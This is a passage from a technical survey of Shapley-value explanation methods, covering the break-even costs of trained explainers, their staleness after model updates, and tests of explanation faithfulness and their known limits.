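These values of m cover the range in which sampling matched FastSHAP on tabular data. A fair calculation should use the m at which sampling is as accurate as the explainer. Better sampling methods reduce m, which raises the break-even number of explanations. Sending a share p of the inputs back for sampling, as in *Selective Explanations*, raises it to about T/((1 − p)·m), which is 25% higher if p is 20%.

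With a large language model at $0.006 per call, the 16 million calls needed for training would cost $96,000. A sampled explanation with 2,000 calls costs $12, so training would save money only after 8,000 explanations.

The break-even point varies widely across published results. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) measured it in model calls for networks that simulate physical processes such as waves and airflow. The other rows of the table follow from the running times in the FastSHAP and LightningSHAP papers.

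| Explainer and data | Alternative | Explanations to break even |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | KernelSHAP | 135 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | KernelSHAP | 1,530 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 800,000 |
| FastSHAP, Census | All coalitions | 26,000 |
| FastSHAP, Census | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 280,000 |
| LightningSHAP, Census | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 148,000 |
| OperatorSHAP, physical simulations | KernelSHAP or RegressionMSR | 11,000 to 370,000 |

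Training FastSHAP starts to save time after fewer explanations when each model call is slow and the input has many features, as with the images. The Census data has only 12 features, so there are 4,096 coalitions. Up to about 26,000 rows, computing the exact Shapley values takes less time than training FastSHAP to approximate them.

These comparisons don't control for accuracy. On Census, Unbiased KernelSHAP, a corrected version of KernelSHAP, was also far more accurate than FastSHAP, so an analyst who can wait a few milliseconds per row has little reason to train an explainer. The calculation also leaves out the value of speed. A bank that shows customers an explanation with every decision may accept a long training run to get instant answers.

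### When the model or the inputs change

A trained explainer describes only the model it was trained on, so the analyst has to retrain it after each model update. The break-even number therefore applies to the explanations needed between two updates. Stiller and colleagues expect that few people outside industry will need that many.

Out-of-date scores may look valid. Suppose an update adds 3·x3 to the toy model. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 3 to 6 and the correct scores become (2, 0.5, 3.5). The old explainer still predicts (2, 0.5, 0.5). FastSHAP's correction then divides the missing 3 equally, which gives (3, 1.5, 1.5). These scores add up to the new output but are too high for x1 and x2 and too low for x3. The gap before the correction is a better sign that the explainer is out of date, and measuring it takes only two model calls.

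Napolitano and Cagliero simulated a network-attack detection system that retrains its model daily, and they retrained the explainers each time. LightningSHAP took up to 70% less total time than FastSHAP. Permutation sampling was much slower, but its error was less than a tenth of LightningSHAP's.

Continuing to train the old explainer may take less computation than training a new one. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the explainer alongside an agent whose behaviour changes throughout training. In a small version of Mastermind, the results suggest that explanations can stay up to date if the updates are frequent enough to follow the larger changes in behaviour. Sampling methods would have to recompute every explanation after each change.

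Even if the model stays the same, the explainer makes errors on new kinds of input because it has learned to be accurate only on average over its training data. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2024), which trains an explainer by trial and reward, notes that its method and amortized ones both need a large and varied training set. That can be hard to get when the data are private. One way to flag unfamiliar inputs is to check whether several explainers disagree, as in *Selective Explanations*.

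Adding a column to the data requires training a new explainer, because FastSHAP accepts only inputs of a fixed size. OperatorSHAP relaxes this restriction for physical simulations, where the number of measurement points often varies. It predicts a density of importance over space, and adding up that density over a region gives the region's score. One explainer can therefore handle grids of 64 and 1,024 points.

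*ExplainerPFN* (2026) removes the need for retraining because it never calls the model. Its network, trained in advance on synthetic tables with known Shapley values, predicts the scores for a new table. It was about as accurate as explainers fitted to between two and ten real SHAP explanations. But its scores describe what is typical for such data, so they would stay the same if an update made the model rely on a different column without changing its predictions.

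## Testing whether a cheap explanation is right

An explanation that takes little compute can be wrong because its scores are far from the exact values of the measure they approximate. More model calls reduce this estimation error, but even an explanation with accurate scores can be wrong if the measure doesn't answer the user's question.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's logic. They note that this is hard to check because the logic is hidden, which is why people want an explanation. All the available tests therefore check something narrower than faithfulness.

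### Comparing estimates with exact values

To measure estimation error, an analyst needs a case where the exact Shapley values are known. With up to about 20 features, the analyst can compute them by evaluating every coalition. TreeSHAP computes exact values for decision trees, and VeriSHAP does so for some small networks.

Analysts can test explanations on synthetic functions with any number of features. If a function is a sum of products of features, every feature equals 1 and the baseline is zero, then a product of k features with coefficient c adds exactly c/k to the Shapley value of each feature in it. An analyst can therefore build a function of 1,000 features and know every Shapley value in advance.

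None of these cases is a large neural network. Tests on tree models favour estimators that use trees, and OddSHAP's lead shrank or disappeared on neural networks. Synthetic functions are only as realistic as the interactions the analyst puts into them.

A closer test is to run the comparison on the large model itself, with fewer features. If the analyst divides a prompt into 12 paragraphs, evaluating all 4,096 coalitions costs about $25 at the earlier price of $0.006 per call. The analyst can then check how close an estimator gets to the exact values with 200 calls. An estimator that handles 12 paragraphs well may still fail on 1,000 words, because the grouping hides every interaction within a paragraph.

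Agreement between different methods is a poor test of whether an explanation is right. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement can arise without estimation error because the methods measure different things.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test checks whether the features with the highest scores affect the output:

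1. Rank the features by score.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value and run the model.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue to the end of the ranking.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed. A steep early fall is a good result.

An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a steep early rise is good. For the toy model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), deleting x1 first gives outputs of 3, 1, 0 and 0. Deleting x1 last gives 3, 2, 2 and 0, which is worse because the output falls more slowly.

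A deletion test can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right, because its curve depends only on the order of the features. The Shapley values (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the remove-one scores (2, 1, 1) produce the same curve, and so would (100, 1, 1).

A fixed ranking also isn't always the best way to choose which features to remove, because the best pair may not include the best single feature. Butler and colleagues instead used each surrogate to choose the whole set at once. Removing the sets chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the LASSO. SPEX beat the LASSO only on film reviews, because the budget was too small for SPEX on the other three datasets.

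The most serious weakness is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and most of the original fall came from the images being unlike the training data. A steep deletion curve may likewise mean only that a ranking produces inputs that confuse the model.

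Comparing each curve with the curve for a random ranking helps but doesn't solve the problem, because removing a solid patch disrupts a network's predictions differently than removing scattered pixels does.

### Predicting the output on unseen masks

R² does test the sizes of the scores. The analyst draws random masks that the method hasn't used, runs the model on each, predicts the outputs from the explanation, and computes

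R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (variation in the outputs)

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the average output has a negative R².

Kang and colleagues used this test to compare methods that need little computation with methods that need a lot, on the same models. For film reviews, they explained DistilBERT's output on 160 texts in eight length groups, using about 16,000 to 43,000 masks per text, and then tested the explanations on 10,000 new masks. The last column of the table shows Faith-Banzhaf, a regression with a separate term for every interaction up to a fixed size, at the largest size they could run.

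| Words | SHAP | LIME | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 128–255 | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | – |

SPEX was about as accurate as the exhaustive regression, which lists every interaction, wherever both could run. On HotpotQA, SPEX's lead over LIME shrank as the inputs got longer. With 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX had an R² of 0.87 and LIME had 0.38. With 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX had 0.63 and LIME had 0.53.

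SHAP's results look very poor, especially compared with those of LIME, which fits a LASSO and, like SHAP, gives one score per feature. Butler and colleagues cite SHAP's negative R² as a reason to compare their method with the LASSO rather than with SHAP.

### Why exact Shapley values can have a negative R²

The output predicted from SHAP scores is the value of the empty coalition plus the scores of the features that are present. The efficiency property guarantees that this prediction is correct when all the features are present, but not when only half of them are.

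Suppose the output is the product of five features, so it is 1 when all five are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature has an exact Shapley value of 0.2. When two or three features are present, their Shapley values sum to 0.4 or 0.6, but the output is 0. The table compares exact Shapley values with the best linear fit to all coalitions, weighted equally, for products of different sizes.

| Features in the product | R² of exact Shapley values | R² of the best linear fit |
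|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −3.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | −7.88 | 0.16 |

This table has no estimation error, so a strongly negative R² doesn't mean that the Shapley values were computed badly. It also doesn't mean that they rank the features badly. In this example, multiplying the scores by a constant and shifting the starting value would give the best linear fit. An analyst can compare the two methods more fairly by allowing this adjustment, which means using the squared correlation instead of R².

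The LASSO has the opposite problem. For the product of five features, the best linear fit gives each feature a coefficient of 1/16. These coefficients add up to about 0.31, but the output is 1, so using them to divide the output among the features would leave more than two thirds of it unassigned.

Kang and colleagues call SHAP's low R² "unsurprising" because Shapley values are only meant to add up to the output. This defence seems right. The result counts against using SHAP scores to predict what happens when someone removes half of a document, but not against using them to divide one prediction among its inputs.

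Estimation error may still explain part of the very low values for long texts, where the budget was only about 20 to 40 masks per word. But it can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP also had an R² of −1.09 on HotpotQA inputs with 8 to 15 sentences, where it used at least 16,000 masks and there were at most 32,768 possible coalitions.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "RemOve And Retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar inputs:

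1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images, and measure its accuracy on the changed test images.
4. Repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.
5. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

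With 18 methods and three datasets, this takes about 1,350 training runs. This kind of test is for researchers comparing methods, not for an analyst checking one explanation.

Several popular methods did poorly. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method for images) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad averages 15 noisy gradients but did worse than a single gradient. Squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random.

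*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports another test, which removed pixels from the small images of CIFAR-10. When DeepSHAP or integrated gradients determined which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone.

But a flat curve doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. If an image contains two clues to its class and the original network uses only one, a correct explanation ranks that clue first. When that clue is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the other, and accuracy stays the same. ROAR has the same limitation as LOCO, because both measure what a retrained model can do without a feature.

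An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use in ROAR's favour shows the difference. Their data had 16 features, all containing the same random noise, and only four also carried information about the label. Ranking the 12 uninformative features as most important should be the worst possible ranking. With ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. Without retraining, it fell quickly. This fall probably reflects the original model's reliance on those 12 features, though Hooker and colleagues treat it as misleading. A linear model can use a feature that contains only the shared noise to subtract that noise from the others. The ranking therefore described the model better than it described the data.

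ROAR also favours smooth explanations. In the CIFAR-10 test, blurring one method's scores improved its result enough to match the best methods. Blurring adds no information about the network, so it shouldn't make an explanation more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same "blurriness bias" in ROAR and the related test ROAD. The bias probably arises because a new network can predict a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large missing patch.

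### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that takes much less computation. The analyst explains an input, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, explains the same input again and compares the two sets of scores. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. The analyst can randomise all the layers at once, or one at a time starting from the output. Another version compares the original network's scores with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

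An edge detector fails this test because it never uses the network, even though the object outlines it highlights can look like a convincing explanation.

But passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is right. A method that listed the correct scores in reverse order would also pass, because its scores would change with the weights. Methods that only remove features and record the output almost always pass, since random weights change the outputs. The test is therefore most useful for gradient and relevance methods, whose rules can produce plausible patterns from the input and the architecture alone.

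### Choosing between two flawed value functions

Even perfect estimates of Shapley values inherit the flaws of the value function. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar et al. (2020) argue that analysts have to choose between two kinds of value function, and that both can mislead.

Suppose A and B are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A model outputs A·B, and the input being explained has A = B = 1. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the output, so A and B each score 1/2. Now suppose the data also has a column C that the model ignores and that always equals B.

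With conditional replacement, A's score rises to 2/3 even though the model is the same, while B and C score 1/6 each. C gets credit because knowing C reveals B. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits could therefore reach different results just because one included an extra column.

With marginal replacement, C scores 0, while A and B keep their scores of 1/2. But B and C never disagree, so a second model that outputs A·C would give the same predictions for every possible row, and its scores would be 1/2 for C and 0 for B. If B is a protected attribute such as sex, the second model appears not to use it.

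A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave fairly on the unrealistic rows that KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's explanations of these models hid the discrimination.

One reply is that each value function suits a legitimate question. Someone who wants to know which columns a program reads should use marginal replacement, which never gives credit to an unused column. Someone investigating whether a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race may want conditional replacement, which gives credit to related columns. On this view, authors only need to report which value function they used, as Sarpong and Commey recommend.

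Another proposal, by Frye and colleagues, uses causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features are added. If B causes C, the method always adds B before C, so B gets all the credit they share. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

Reporting the value function answers the objection that Shapley values are ambiguous, but it doesn't protect an auditor from a model built to deceive, because the attack works even when everyone knows how the auditor will replace the features.

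### Irrelevant features with non-zero scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define relevance logically in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no feature can be left out without losing this guarantee. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

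One of their examples has three inputs, each 0 or 1. If x3 = 1, the model outputs x1. If x3 = 0, it outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1. For the input (0, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x1 at 0 guarantees this result, so x2 and x3 are irrelevant. But if v(S) is the average output over all inputs that match the explained one on S, the exact Shapley values are −0.042 for x2 and 0.083 for x3, compared with −0.417 for x1.

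In a more troubling example, the model outputs 1 if x4 = 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x1, x2 and x3 at 1 guarantees that output, so x4 is irrelevant, yet it has the largest score, at 0.17. The other three score −0.12 each.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found such cases by searching functions with up to four inputs. It also found relevant features with a score of exactly zero. The later paper proves that functions with these problems also exist for larger numbers of features.

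The calculations are correct, but whether they refute Shapley values depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. In the last example, the model can output 1 only if x4 is 1, so learning that x4 is 1 doubles the average output. The positive score reflects that effect. It doesn't mean that x4 was needed to guarantee this output of 0. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero only for a feature that makes no difference to any coalition, and x4 does make a difference.

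Huang and Marques-Silva reply that influential papers on Shapley values claimed more than this, for example that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero. Their examples refute that looser claim. A user can't read a score of zero as "irrelevant" or a large score as "necessary".

The proofs give little indication of how often this happens in practice. For four features, they show that an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, or 0.4%. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their minimums as loose, so the real share may be much higher, but random logical functions aren't a good guide to trained models anyway. Their alternative, finding the minimal sufficient sets, also takes a lot of computation. It is fast relative to the size of the function's truth table, but that table doubles with every added feature.

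### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a score can show how the output would change if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

If a method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a feature's score doesn't show which way the output will move when that feature changes slightly. Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an explained input of x = 1. The first outputs x. The second outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any such method must give x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

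The theorem extends this to models with many features. It has four premises:

- The method is complete, which is another name for efficiency.
- The method is linear in the following sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.
- Some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
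- The model could be any member of a flexible class, such as neural networks that can represent piecewise linear functions.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions. Under these conditions, for any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, there is a model that responds in each way, and the feature gets the same score in both models. A user who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of telling the two responses apart better than by random guessing. This applies even to exact scores, so a better estimator wouldn't help.

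The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, remove-one scores or LASSO coefficients, because these generally don't add up to the required total. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe it too broadly when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes.

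The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may not contain such awkward bends. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of random polynomials with one feature, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and whether there was a large effect.

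SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, every method was close to random, but this test was unusually hard because each feature was a single pixel.

A stronger reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer this question. It compares a prediction with a baseline, so it can help explain why an applicant's predicted risk is above average without showing what the applicant should change. But people do use it to judge what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

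### Related limits for correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves some pairs of features unranked. A stable ranking stays the same across equally accurate models, but those models may rely on different features, and a faithful ranking has to reflect that difference. The four-line proof has been checked by computer in the Lean proof language. The result matters to a scientist who wants conclusions that survive retraining, but not to an auditor with one fixed model.

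*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for group scores, which is another reason to group features that belong together.

### Testing the question directly

Once a user has a precise question, running the model on the relevant inputs can answer it without any importance scores. To find out whether a feature matters near a given input, Bilodeau and colleagues sample n values of that feature within the range of interest and check whether the output ever moves. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the range has width δ and the effect to be found has size ε, the chance of detecting it is

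1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each call has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five calls have a 92% chance. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. If several features can change together, the number of calls needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would require about 20,000 calls.

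Directly testing a few suspected features therefore takes little compute, while searching through all combinations takes a lot. An explanation that takes little compute to produce can identify which features to test. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar use in drug discovery, where scientists use importance scores to form hypotheses and then verify them with physical experiments.

Testing only the top-ranked features misses any that the explanation overlooked, so the analyst should also test a random sample of low-ranked ones. If none of 50 such features has an effect, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the low-ranked features do. This bound covers only effects that appear when one feature changes alone, so the analyst should remove suspected duplicates together.
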